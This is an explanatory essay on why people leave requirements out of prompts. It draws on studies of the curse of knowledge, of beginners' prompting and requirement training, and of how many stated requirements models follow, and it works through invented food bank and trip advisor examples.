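But effort can't explain everything. In another experiment, speakers described a shape to a partner while keeping a second shape hidden. When the hidden shape differed from the first only in size, speakers tended to mention size, even when this put them at a disadvantage by giving away what they were hiding. "The small triangle" takes more effort to say than "the triangle", and the extra word is useful only to someone who can see both shapes. The Mandarin speakers also saved no effort by ticking "yes" when asked whether the listener had understood.

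Both processes probably contribute to short prompts, but they call for different responses. A writer who is saving effort needs to know whether the reader will ask about what is missing, while a writer under the curse of knowledge doesn't know that anything is missing and needs someone to point it out.

Waiting for questions is risky even between people. In the Mandarin experiment, speaker and listener both believed they had succeeded on 61% of the phrases, and they were wrong about 48% of those. Neither would have had reason to ask. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* also cites a study of hospital interns handing over patients at the end of a shift, when they could ask questions. For 60% of the patients, the incoming intern missed what the departing intern considered the most important point, yet the interns rated the handovers highly.

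Language models have tended to ask fewer questions than people do. People use grounding acts, such as clarifying questions, to check that they understand each other. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison in which dialogue written by language models was 77.5% less likely than human dialogue to include these acts. Newer models may ask more. Still, a writer who leaves out details, expecting the model to ask for them, may instead get an answer based on guesses.

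### Whether a language model is that kind of reader

A language model knows what a refrigerated van is, roughly what one costs and what a board of trustees does, probably better than most people Dana could ask. That knowledge is one reason the models Yang and colleagues tested met many requirements that their prompts didn't state. But a model can't know about the spoiled milk unless someone tells it or gives it access to the records. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) says that AI systems have "little or zero shared context" with their users. This claim is the paper's motivation for building software that learns about people by observing their computer use, not a measured result.

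The curse of knowledge should therefore do little harm when a prompt leaves out general knowledge, but more when it leaves out facts about the writer's situation. A model's general knowledge might even make writers more careless about including those facts. Savitsky and colleagues (2011) describe a "closeness-communication bias" in which people overestimate how well they communicate even more with friends than with strangers. A friend often knows more than a stranger, but not as much more as the speaker assumes. Likewise, *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026) found that Italians overestimated their understanding of a speaker more when the speaker used Spanish than when the speaker used a Chinese dialect. If familiarity generally makes people overconfident, a model that writes fluently about van leasing may seem to know the food bank too. However, nobody in these studies was communicating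 with a machine.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Research reviewed in *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (2025) shows that people consistently adapt their language when they talk to a computer. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), people trying AI agents for the first time were often unsure how much detail to give. Some wrote only the first step of the task. Others wrote long, detailed prompts to keep the agent from making mistakes because, unlike the confident tappers, they worried about being misunderstood. Other people, especially newcomers, may treat a chatbot as they would a person.

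*Neural Transparency* (2025) comes closest to a direct test. Participants wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions for a chatbot, and predicted from 0 to 10 how strongly the chatbot would show traits such as empathy. The researchers compared these predictions with activity inside the model, using patterns that earlier work had linked to each trait. For all fifteen traits they could analyze, people who predicted more of a trait tended to get more of it, but the predicted and measured levels differed significantly for eleven.

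So people can misjudge what their own prompts will do, but the experiment doesn't show why. The participants might have known too little about the model, which is different from the curse of knowledge, where the writer knows something the reader doesn't. The comparison also depends on converting the model's internal activity to the same scale as people's ratings, and that activity is not the same as what users see in the model's replies.

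A proper test would give some people private background about a task but not others. Both groups would read the same prompt and predict what a model would produce. If the informed group expected better results than the model delivered, and the uninformed group didn't, the curse of knowledge would be the likely cause. Without such results, the claim that the curse of knowledge explains gaps in prompts rests mostly on analogy. The analogy is reasonable for facts that only the writer has, but weak for anything a model can be expected to know.

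### Finding a reader without the context

Trying harder does little to correct this bias. Neither warnings to Keysar and Henly's speakers nor money for Camerer and colleagues' students eliminated it. Seeing how other people actually perform may help more. In *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006) found that people predicted others' performance better after experience and feedback on how those others had done. Camerer and colleagues had found no benefit from feedback, but they used a different task with only eight rounds, and only thirteen students received feedback. Tullis and Feder trace the curse of knowledge to a lack of cues about what other people know, which is a reason to expect such evidence to help.

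A more direct solution is to ask someone who doesn't know what you know. The students who hadn't seen the companies' results were good judges of what others without the results would think. But when Loewenstein and colleagues let participants hire someone to predict how uninformed people would perform, most hired an informed person and earned less as a result. A prompt writer could easily make the same mistake by asking the colleague who knows the project best to review the prompt.

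The helper should carry out the instruction, or at least describe exactly what they would do. Asking whether the instruction is clear reveals little. The Mandarin listeners, for example, thought they had understood 85% of the phrases when they had understood 44%. Suppose Dana gives her prompt to a neighbor and asks for an outline of the report. The neighbor plans a section on delivering hot meals, which the food bank doesn't do. Dana now knows that the prompt never explains what the van would carry. If she had asked whether the prompt made sense, the neighbor would probably have said yes.

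If no outsider is available, even a colleague who knows the background may judge the prompt better than its writer can, as Keysar and Henly's overhearers did with spoken sentences. Neither kind of reader has a proven record with prompts. A human reader may also be confused by things a model would understand, so some of the gaps they find won't need filling.

A language model can play the outsider too, but a model that has discussed the project with the writer is a poor choice. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested models that wrote lines for a character who knew less than the model did. Most could correctly identify what the character didn't know, yet they let that information slip into the character's lines. Keeping the information out of the model's input was the most reliable remedy. Describing the reader may not be enough, since *Measuring and Reducing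 Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that telling models about their audience has had limited effect on other tasks. This suggests that Dana should open a new conversation, with any memory of earlier ones switched off, and paste in only the prompt.

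## Writing a prompt without experience, and what training changes

Most of the evidence so far comes from people listing objectives or communicating with each other. Researchers have also watched beginners write prompts and found that they leave out much of what they want. Practicing with a chatbot does little to correct this. Training that points out each missing requirement has worked better, but people still miss a lot afterward.

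### What beginners did in 2023

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues asked ten people with little prompting experience to improve a chatbot that guides a cook through a recipe. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2020. Participants used a tool called BotDesigner, which let them collect sample conversations, mark the errors and check whether a new prompt fixed them.

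Few worked that systematically. They tended to try changes without a plan and to draw conclusions from a single conversation. If one reply improved, they thought they had solved the problem, and if one instruction failed, they decided the chatbot couldn't follow it. They expected the chatbot to infer what a person would from the same words. They also preferred giving instructions to giving examples, although examples often worked well with models at the time.

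Testing so little makes omissions hard to find. For example, someone who tests the chatbot only by playing a cook who has every ingredient won't discover that the prompt lacks instructions for substitutions.

The study had ten participants and no comparison group, so it can describe these habits but can't establish how common they are. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could also change GPT-3's output a lot, so trying different phrasings was more reasonable then than it may seem now.

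Later studies find some of the same habits. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) found that 120 beginning programmers struggled to write and edit prompts. Tran, Marwan and Price (2026) report in *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* that those students solved only 57% of the problems, usually after several attempts, and had no consistent method for revising.

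In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) saw much the same with GPT-4o, a far more capable OpenAI model. They gave fifteen novices an ordinary prompting tutorial and later let them test and revise a prompt. Five of them changed nothing, eight changed only things like wording or grammar, and two changed what the prompt required. Many participants in the study also never considered that a board game might end in a tie, so they didn't ask for a message announcing one.

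Beginners therefore still revise prompts without a plan and test them too little, as they did with GPT-3. Expecting the model to infer what a person would is less of a mistake now, because newer models fill in more of what a prompt leaves out. It is less clear whether beginners still avoid putting examples in their prompts.

### Three gaps between a goal and a prompt

Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for these difficulties in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*. Ordinary software has buttons and menus that show users what they might do next, but an empty chat box accepts anything, so users have to work out their intentions on their own. They use the term "gulf of envisioning" for the distance between a person's initial intentions and a prompt that would produce a good result.

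Their example is someone who asks for "a toast for Taylor". A fuller prompt would explain that Taylor is the writer's best friend and is retiring, and that the toast should last about five minutes, include some humor and mention golf. Three gaps can keep those details out of the prompt:

- **The capability gap** is not knowing exactly what the task should be. Someone who asks for a one-page summary of a two-page text may not have decided which points to keep. They would make that choice while writing the summary themselves, but they are handing over the writing, so they may never make it. The prompt then omits the decisions that the task involves.
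- **The instruction gap** is not knowing how to tell the model what to do. The writer may have a particular kind of humor in mind but only write "make it funny". The requirement is in the prompt, but the detail that would settle its meaning isn't.
- **The intentionality gap** is not knowing what to expect from the output. Someone who hasn't thought about what makes a good toast can't say how to judge one, so the prompt omits the criteria for success. The writer may also accept the first draft, or only polish it, because they have nothing to compare it with.

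The curse of knowledge could contribute to the instruction gap, since "funny" is clear to someone who already has the jokes in mind. It can't explain the other two gaps so easily, because there the writer hasn't yet worked out what to say.

Subramonyam and colleagues based this framework on earlier psychology and an analysis of three existing interfaces, not on an experiment. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as a core challenge, but this doesn't test the framework.

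*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu et al., 2025) comes closer to a test. It compares two possible reasons why beginning programmers fail to get working code from a model. They may lack the technical vocabulary, or they may not realize how much information the model needs. The information students included mattered more than their vocabulary, so at least for programming, lessons on phrasing address the smaller problem. But a programming exercise has a definite right answer, so the result could be different for a prompt asking for a toast.

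### Teaching people to state requirements

Ma and colleagues tested whether training helps people leave out less. They recruited people with little or no background in language technology, from fields such as graphic design, literature and mechanical engineering, and randomly assigned them to two kinds of training. After excluding two who lost interest, they had fifteen in each group.

Before and after the training, participants looked at two applications and wrote prompts to reproduce them. One was a game, either Tic-Tac-Toe or Connect Four. The other was a chatbot that either gave travel advice or helped people outline a piece of writing. Experts had listed the requirements for each application. According to *What You Say = What You Want?* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, Tic-Tac-Toe had nine requirements, such as restarting when a player presses R, and the outlining chatbot had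 six, such as asking about the intended audience and tone.

The score was the average of the percentage of listed requirements that the prompt stated correctly and the percentage of desired features that appeared when GPT-4o followed the prompt.

Both groups trained for 40 minutes, using a Tetris game and an email proofreader. The requirement group described the two applications to a tutoring chatbot, which compared each description with the experts' list and responded to the most serious flaw. If someone forgot the title above the Tetris board, the tutor might ask what was on top of the board. If someone wrote only that keys move the pieces, the tutor might show them a game in which pieces could also move upward. The comparison group watched a 20-minute video of standard advice, such as giving clear instructions, assigning the model a role and including examples, and then practiced writing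 prompts in ChatGPT.

| | Requirement training | Ordinary prompt training |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before training | 21.9% | 24.8% |
| Average gain | 19.1 points | 0.7 points |
| Time spent on the final test | 19 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Average prompt length on the final test | 796 characters | 458 characters |
| People who changed requirements when revising | 8 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

The requirement group nearly doubled its score, mainly by leaving out less. Average omissions per participant fell from 5.6 to 3.2, while incorrect or ambiguous requirements rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7. The group still averaged only about 41% after training, and its best score was 63%.

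The longer prompts suggest that the training worked partly by convincing people there was more to say, as a warning convinced Bond and colleagues' students. If so, a one-sentence warning might produce some of the same gain. Ma and colleagues didn't include a group that received only a warning, so we can't tell how much the tutor's feedback added.

The requirement training was also more like the test than the video was, since the training and the test both involved spotting the features of a finished application. The result is good evidence that feedback on particular omissions prepares people for this kind of test better than general advice does, but weaker evidence about their own projects, because every requirement in the test came from an example that participants could examine. Dana, the food bank manager, has no finished report to copy, and nothing on her screen would remind her about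 the volunteers' licenses.

### Whether better requirements produce better outputs

Across all the prompts, the two halves of the score had a correlation of 0.71. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the prompts by their requirements and by their outputs gave the same order. Some of this correlation comes from the design of the score, because both halves check for the same features.

Prompts with more omissions tended to produce worse outputs (a correlation of −0.49), but the number of incorrect or ambiguous requirements was almost uncorrelated with output quality (0.05). Ma and colleagues conclude that models can correct inaccuracies but struggle to supply missing information. However, participants averaged only 0.6 inaccuracies, compared with 4.4 omissions, so an effect of inaccuracies would have been harder to detect. Yang and colleagues removed requirements deliberately, so their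 experiments are better evidence that omissions themselves make outputs worse.

Connect Four was the exception, with a correlation of only 0.10. GPT-4o sometimes wrote a text-only version of the game and sometimes a graphical one. The text versions always announced whose turn it was, even if the prompt didn't ask for that. The graphical versions usually left the announcement out, and only one of the six participants who correctly asked for it and got a graphical game received it. Asking for a visual feature, such as highlighting a column, made a graphical version more likely, so stating one requirement could make the model less likely to meet another.

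### A prompt before and after training

The two prompts below are invented but use requirements from the study's Connect Four task. Players take turns dropping pieces into columns, and the first to line up four wins. A beginner might start with this:

> Write an interactive Connect Four game in Python for two players. They take turns dropping pieces, and the first to get four in a row wins. Make it look nice and easy to play.

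After requirement training, the same person might write:

> Write a Connect Four game in Python for two players.
>
> - Mark the pieces with X and O instead of colored circles.
> - Show a message saying whose turn it is.
> - Highlight the column that the mouse is over.
> - When a player gets four in a row, cross out the winning cells.

Most of the first prompt restates rules that any capable model knows, and "nice" could mean almost anything. The second describes how this game differs from the usual one, but it doesn't include a message for when the board fills up without a winner. Someone who stops testing as soon as a player wins will never see that case.

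Removing the word "interactive" from a prompt may also help. Two participants used it, and a tool that rewrites prompts turned their prompts into requests for a web application, which is much harder to build. The resulting code worked poorly.

### What a single lesson can do

Few people will spend 40 minutes with a tutor that already has the right answers. Tran and colleagues tested a 45-minute class, which is easier to provide, with 55 students from a first-year engineering course. The comparison group took a class of the same length on reading code.

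In each test, students saw sample inputs and outputs for eight small programs and had to write prompts that would make a model reproduce them. The prompting class taught students to describe the input, the output and how to get from one to the other, and to consider unusual cases such as an empty list. It also gave them a template that ended with a space for an example, which might help with the reluctance to include examples that Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed.

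Scores rose by 10.8 percentage points after the prompting class and by 1.1 points after the other class. After adjusting for differences between students, Tran and colleagues estimate that the prompting class raised scores by about three quarters of a problem out of eight. The 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about one and a half problems, so the class probably helped, but not by much. Part of the benefit may have come from familiarity with the test, because only the prompting class practiced on the same kind of problem. Tran also designed the lesson and taught every session.

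Students' confidence rose much more than their scores. On a scale converted to percentages, confidence rose by 35.4 points after the prompting class and by 21.9 points after the class on reading code, where students hardly improved. A rise in confidence is therefore a poor sign that students have learned to prompt.

The class produced a smaller gain than the requirement training, but the two studies used such different tests that their figures are hard to compare. One possible reason for the smaller gain is that a template covers the same kinds of information for everyone, while the tutor responded to what each person had missed. Bond and colleagues' students likewise left as many gaps with general headings as with a blank page.

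### What beginners leave out

Ma and colleagues report how many requirements people missed but don't break the number down by kind. Their examples include unusual cases, such as a tie, and departures from convention, such as crossing out the winning cells.

Audience and purpose are often missing too. In *If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software* (2025), professional designers and laypeople wrote scenarios about someone using software they would like to have. Most of the weaker scenarios had missing or incoherent roles and no problem for the software to solve. Many only listed wishes without explaining why someone would want them. Despite their experience, many of the professionals also scored poorly on writing for their audience. The scenarios weren't prompts, but the researchers gave them to a language model to develop further, and clear roles and unambiguous wording improved the results.

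For code, the missing information is more technical. *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models* (2026) used an automatic process to revise prompts until the generated code passed its tests. The useful additions included exact inputs and outputs, conditions that must hold before and after the program runs, and examples. This shows what information the model needed, but the prompt writers might have known all of it.

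The intentionality gap suggests that beginners also omit criteria for success, although this prediction comes from the framework rather than from a count of what real prompts leave out.

### Whether stronger models reduce the cost

Ma and colleagues ran the same prompts through o3-mini, a later OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. Its outputs had more of the desired features and scored 9.7 points higher on average. The people who had learned to state requirements benefited more. Their gain from training rose from 19 to 23 points, while the comparison group's rose from about 1 to 2. The correlation between requirements and outputs also increased, from 0.71 to 0.80, so the newer model was mainly better at doing what the prompt asked.

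Both models are now old, and current ones may infer more of what people want. The tool that rewrote participants' prompts gives some idea of what a model can infer. It often added a tie message, which many games have, but in 51 opportunities it never added the instruction to cross out the winning cells, because nothing in the prompts suggested it. With the tool's help, the comparison group's gain rose to 7.3 points, still well below the 19.1 points the requirement group gained without it. Ma and colleagues tried only one fairly simple tool, which didn't use the outputs.

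The tasks also made omissions unusually damaging. Ma and colleagues chose applications that a model wouldn't produce by default, and the games came from a programming course whose instructors had added odd features to stop students from cheating with AI. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a model needs far less explanation for a common request, such as correcting the grammar in an email.

Stronger models seem to need less explanation of how to carry out a task. In *Educating future engineers about LLMs* (2026), students wrote prompts asking models to plan a path. The instructor explained that a model without built-in reasoning needed step-by-step guidance, while a reasoning model could do well with a short description of the task. When students gave the reasoning model unnecessary goals, such as minimizing the number of changes along the way, its plans tended to incur slightly more penalties.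 The correlation was weak (0.196), but it is a reason not to lengthen the prompt after every disappointing output.

A path-planning problem includes its goal, so a model that reasons well can work out the steps. But it can't work out by reasoning alone that a particular user wants X's and O's instead of circles. A better model may even make it harder to notice that the prompt left this out. Ma and colleagues point out that a model with a strong default may have no reason to ask a question, and a user who forgot to mention the X's and O's could receive a polished, working game with circles.

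## Choosing which requirements to state and which to leave to the model

A writer who knows every requirement still has to decide which to put in the prompt. Models meet many requirements without being told, and they are more likely to miss something when a prompt asks for more. The evidence supports stating requirements that apply only in special cases or are specific to the application, and leaving out those the model already meets reliably. It also supports retesting both the stated and the omitted requirements whenever the model changes. Most of this evidence concerns developers' prompts, which have to work for many users.

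### How developers build up a prompt

For *Prompts Are Programs Too! Understanding How Developers Build Software Containing Prompts* (2024), Liang, Lin and colleagues interviewed 20 developers who had written prompts for use inside software. Eleven described starting with a basic prompt that explained the task. Developers then ran the prompt, read the outputs and often added an instruction when they saw something wrong. One estimated that about 80% of the requirements came from observing outputs, and said "I knew what I wanted 20% of the time".

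This method finds a missing requirement only if the developer happens to read an output that violates it. Yang and colleagues work out how many outputs that takes. Let p be the chance that a single output reveals the problem. It is the product of three chances: that the requirement applies to the request, that the model violates it when it applies, and that the developer notices. If the outputs are independent, finding the problem with probability s requires reading

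N = log(1 − s) / log(1 − p)

outputs. Suppose that one in five requests to the trip advisor is for a trip abroad, that the model forgets the visa reminder half the time, and that the developer always notices. Then p = 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1, and the developer must read 29 outputs for a 95% chance of finding the problem. A developer who notices only half of the missing reminders must read 59. But one who deliberately tests only trips abroad has p = 0.5 and needs just five, so choosing unusual test cases saves a lot of reading.

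Adding a line after each failure also makes prompts grow. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 changed prompts from 243 open-source projects. Additions made up 30.1% of the edits and removals 8.8%. Developers mostly edited the instructions and constraints that guide how the model does its task, where additions outnumbered removals by almost four to one. Many additions probably had nothing to do with failures, since about 60% of the changes accompanied new features and 19% bug fixes. The last two percentages are rough, because a language model sorted the changes using a method with a reported accuracy of 51%.

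Some additions contradicted instructions already in the prompt. One prompt asked for chapters of "a meaningful length and not short" and later added "Keep it short!" Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed only 15 such inconsistencies, but they may have missed others because they hand-checked just the 205 changes that a model had flagged.

Developers also rarely recorded why they had changed a prompt. Only 21.9% of the notes accompanying the changes mentioned the prompt, and most of those were little more than "update prompts". Someone who inherits such a prompt can't tell which lines fixed a real problem and which are safe to delete. That may be one reason developers remove so little.

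### What models do without being told

Yang and colleagues' experiment, in which each prompt stated half of a task's requirements, shows which lines a prompt could do without. The researchers tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. Leaving a requirement out lowered its success rate by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by as much as 93.1 points. Yet in 41.1% of cases, a model met the unstated requirement in at least 98% of its outputs. The share depended heavily on the kind of requirement:

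| Kind of requirement | Met almost always when unstated |
|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every request | 53.2% |
| Conditional | 22.9% |
| Taken from existing prompts | 65.2% |
| Suggested by errors in sample outputs | 21.5% |

The figure for format is based on only five of the 60 requirements, so it could easily have come out differently. The figure for conditional requirements is based on 24, but the scoring inflated it, because an output passed automatically when a requirement didn't apply to the request. A trip advisor that never mentioned visas would score 80% on visa reminders if four in five requests were for domestic trips. Even so, models reached 98% on few conditional requirements.

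Existing prompts contained few of the requirements that models were likely to miss. Only 14.3% of the requirements in them were conditional, and models met most of the rest without being told. However, there were only three of these published prompts, one for each task.

Whether a model met an unstated requirement also depended on what else the prompt said. Across prompts, the success rate for an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice that for a stated one. For example, the trip advisor gave safety guidelines for solo travelers far more often under some prompts than others, though none of those prompts asked for them. A developer who adds a line about restaurants may therefore change unrelated behavior, such as how often the model gives safety guidelines.

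These percentages aren't estimates for real applications, because no users or developers took part and a language model proposed about two thirds of the requirements. The share of unstated requirements that models almost always met also depends on the task. It was only 25.1% when Yang and colleagues added health advice and lesson planning. The main results come from models of 2024 and early 2025. Newer models probably meet more of the requirements, since o3-mini, the only reasoning model of the three, did best. The overall pattern is more dependable than the numbers, because in the two extra tasks, too, models most easily met unstated requirements that concerned format, applied to every request or came from existing prompts.

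### Defaults change with the model

A model that meets an unstated requirement today may stop meeting it after the next update. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Between versions, the success rate fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. With the same prompt, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write product descriptions that were easy to skim.

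Large drops were still uncommon, so these results justify stating requirements whose failure would do serious damage, even if the current model always meets them, but not stating everything as insurance. A stated requirement can still fail after an update. One developer told Liang and colleagues that a minor version change "broke almost everything" and forced the team to rewrite many prompts.

A model update can also make an existing instruction unnecessary or harmful. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide to its newest models, says that GPT-6.2 Astra writes more concisely by default than earlier models, and recommends revisiting instructions such as "be concise". An instruction that once corrected long-winded answers might now make them too short. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, written for an earlier model, similarly says that old prompts often spell out the process because older models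 needed more help, and that these instructions can lead to mechanical answers. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes its advice to begin with "the smallest prompt that preserves the product contract", meaning what the application must do for its users.

The vendor offers this advice without measurements, but it separates two kinds of instructions. The GPT-5.5 guide recommends cutting instructions about how to do the task, while still describing the constraints that matter and what the answer should contain. A visa reminder is the second kind, so a better model isn't a reason to delete it. The GPT-6.2 guide likewise asks developers to describe their project's coding conventions and any particular visual style, which a model can't work out from general knowledge.

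### Why stating everything is no cure

Models may not meet requirements that a prompt leaves out, but they also meet stated requirements less reliably when the prompt contains many of them. Yang and colleagues tested prompts containing 1, 5, 10 or 19 requirements. When a prompt stated only one, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3.

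An average of 85% per requirement still means that most answers miss at least one. If failures were independent, a model that met each of 19 requirements 98.7% of the time would meet all of them in 78% of its answers. At 85.0% each, it would meet all of them in only 5%.

The losses were also uneven. Success fell by more than five points on over a third of the requirements. It fell by 81.3 points on the requirement to use analogies and examples, which GPT-4o almost always met when it was the only requirement but rarely when it was one of 19. About 11% of pairs conflicted, meaning that stating one requirement lowered success on the other by more than five points. For instance, a request to make a code explanation accessible to beginners conflicted with a request to describe how the code handles errors. Success on many other requirements fell without any obvious conflict.

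Even so, models were more likely to meet a requirement stated in a long list than one left out of the prompt. In health advice and lesson planning, they met 78.5% of requirements when the prompt stated 19, and 59.5% of requirements the prompt didn't state. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of prompts, but a gap of 19 points is large. Adding a requirement to a long list mainly makes the model less likely to meet the others. Stating one that the model would have met anyway gains nothing and may lead it to miss another, such as a visa reminder.

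Extra detail can also mislead. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) lists 54 instances in which Claude Sonnet 4 solved a programming problem only after the researchers made the description less specific. These cases don't show that vague descriptions are better on balance.

### Longer lists on newer models

Newer models can follow far more instructions at once when the instructions are simple. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. The best of 20 models included 68% of them. A year later, Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test on newer models. According to its *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one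 dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began missing words at about 750.

The same model does much worse when each instruction applies to the whole text than when each only requires a word to appear somewhere. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to twelve constraints, such as writing an exact number of paragraphs or avoiding a certain letter. GPT-5.5 did best, but with seven constraints it met all of them in fewer than half of its answers. Twelve of the models fell below half with three constraints or fewer.

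Vasileva's constraints were unusually hard. Models failed almost 30% of the time with only one, whereas the models in Yang and colleagues' study almost always met a single requirement. Seven constraints is therefore not a general limit for prompts. The more useful result is that failures were nearly independent, so no combination of constraints avoided the decline. Asking the model to plan first didn't help, and letting it correct itself or try five times allowed it to handle only one or two more constraints.

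Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, mixed the two kinds, asking models to write a short essay under five rules about its form and a growing number of rules about words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of essays with ten rules, 75.0% with 20, 23.8% with 40 and none with 80. If failures were independent, the result for 40 rules would mean that the model followed each rule about 96% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on which rule fails, since leaving a requested word out of an essay matters less than leaving out the visa reminder that a traveler may need.

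Changing the layout or order of the requirements made little consistent difference. Eliav tested bullets, plain text, prose and tables, and none was best for every model. Putting the rules in the system prompt helped some models and hurt others. Vasileva found that a constraint's position in the list hardly mattered, while *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that some models favored later constraints and others didn't. A developer would have to test the order on the model they are using.

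Rewriting a list of instructions helped weaker models follow more of them. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 group related instructions, merge overlapping ones and say which should win in a conflict. With eight to 20 instructions, this raised the share that GPT-5-mini followed by 11.0 percentage points and the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed by 3.3, but made no reliable difference to Sonnet itself. Without the rewriting, the share followed fell from about 96% with one instruction to between 20% and 60% with 20, depending on the model. Some of that fall was unavoidable because the researchers drew instructions at random from a pool of 22, which included both "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words", so nearly every set of 20 contradicted itself.

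All these tests used instructions that a program can check, such as word counts. Developers care about many things that a program can't check, and they often use another model to judge those, which can inflate the results. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites a test with ten instructions at once in which a model judged that 65.7% of answers had followed them all, while a program found only 21.3%. Yang and colleagues also relied partly on a model, but it judged one requirement at a time and nearly always agreed with a human check, so their results are unlikely to be inflated that much.

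### Letting a program choose

A developer with 20 possible requirements can't test every combination by hand. Prompt optimizers are programs that rewrite a prompt to raise its score on some measure. Yang and colleagues tried two existing optimizers with Llama 3.3, on prompts that stated 19 requirements. OpenAI's optimizer rewrites a prompt without running it. The other, COPRO, proposes new versions, runs them and keeps the best. In this study, its choices were guided by a model that rated each output from 1 to 10. Neither optimizer helped consistently, so the researchers built two that use the list of requirements.

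The first, COPRO-R, searches like COPRO but scores each new prompt by its average success rate across all the requirements, including any the prompt leaves out. It put the requirements in a more logical order, merged related ones and sometimes dropped a few.

The second chooses which requirements to state. It treats each one as a switch, rᵢ, which is 1 if the prompt states the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. It then looks for the settings that give the highest score:

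r* = arg max f(r), where r = (r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

f(r) is again the average success rate across all requirements, stated or not. Nineteen switches allow 524,288 combinations, but the optimizer could try only nine prompts. It therefore uses a Bayesian method, which compares the settings in the best trials so far with those in the rest, then tries settings that were more common among the best.

The table gives the average success rate for each method, with the prompt's average length in tokens (words or parts of words) in brackets.

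| | Code explanation | Trip advice | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 75.4% (342) | 80.3% (299) | 83.5% (303) |
| OpenAI's optimizer | 77.4% (765) | 79.8% (1,233) | 84.5% (664) |
| COPRO | 80.4% (351) | 78.5% (234) | 86.8% (207) |
| COPRO-R | 84.2% (337) | 81.1% (281) | 91.3% (220) |
| Bayesian choice of requirements | 77.3% (187) | 81.0% (170) | 92.2% (147) |

COPRO-R raised success by 5.8 points on average and the Bayesian optimizer by 3.8, while making prompts over 40% shorter. The Bayesian optimizer dropped about half of all requirements and 77% of formatting requirements, which models tend to meet anyway. It shortened a real website-building prompt with 25 requirements by 72% and raised its score from 44.1% to 47.4%.

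The gains were uneven. For trip advice, both methods gained less than one point, which is less than the usual variation between prompts. COPRO-R may also outperform ordinary COPRO mostly because it is more efficient. Checking every requirement costs more per trial. When the researchers gave COPRO the same dollar budget for code explanation, it came within 0.2 points of COPRO-R, though it took 2.8 times as long.

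The score also counts every requirement equally, so an optimizer could drop the visa reminder if that slightly improved tone and layout. A developer should give important requirements more weight or keep them in the prompt regardless of the score. This kind of optimizer also can't add a requirement that nobody listed. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) found that optimization did little to repair an underspecified prompt without knowledge from the user. Giving users guidelines on what to include worked much better, with average gains of 15% to 82%.

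### Sorting the trip advisor's requirements

Suppose the trip advisor's developer is considering four requirements: visa reminders, weather warnings, a friendly tone and a summary at the start. The visa reminders and weather warnings apply only in some situations, so the model will probably miss them too often. Models commonly put a summary at the start by default, although that requirement comes from Yang and colleagues' list for explaining code. General findings are less help in predicting tone. A friendly tone is a style requirement, and models often missed those when they were unstated, but it is also found in existing prompts, and models usually met requirements of that kind.

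The developer therefore runs the prompt with and without each line, using trips abroad to test the visa reminder and trips in the rainy season to test the weather warning. These results are invented:

| Requirement | Met when unstated | Met when stated | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa reminder | 55% | 96% | State |
| Weather warning | 40% | 93% | State |
| Friendly tone | 98% | 99% | Leave out, monitor |
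| Summary at the start | 99% | 99% | Leave out |

The two lines to add should say when they apply:

> If the trip crosses a border, tell the traveler to check the visa and entry rules for their nationality. If the weather at that time of year could close an activity or make it dangerous, say so and suggest an alternative.

Stating the tone as well would gain one point. If it also lowered visa reminders from 96% to 94%, it would do more harm than good. A few months later, the developer switches to a newer model, which uses a friendly tone only 70% of the time when the prompt doesn't ask for one. Stating the tone would bring that back to 99%, a gain of 29 points, but would again lower visa reminders by two points. Even a developer who considers a missed visa reminder ten times as bad as an unfriendly answer should now add the line, since 29 is more than 10 × 2.

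The developer can notice that change only by testing requirements that aren't in the prompt. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping a full list of requirements apart from the prompt and checking all of them after each change of model or prompt. Few projects seem ready to do this. Tafreshipour and colleagues searched 101 projects for test cases or sample inputs they could run and found suitable ones in seven. A note beside each line of the prompt, recording which failure the line was meant to fix, would also help the next developer decide whether it is still needed.

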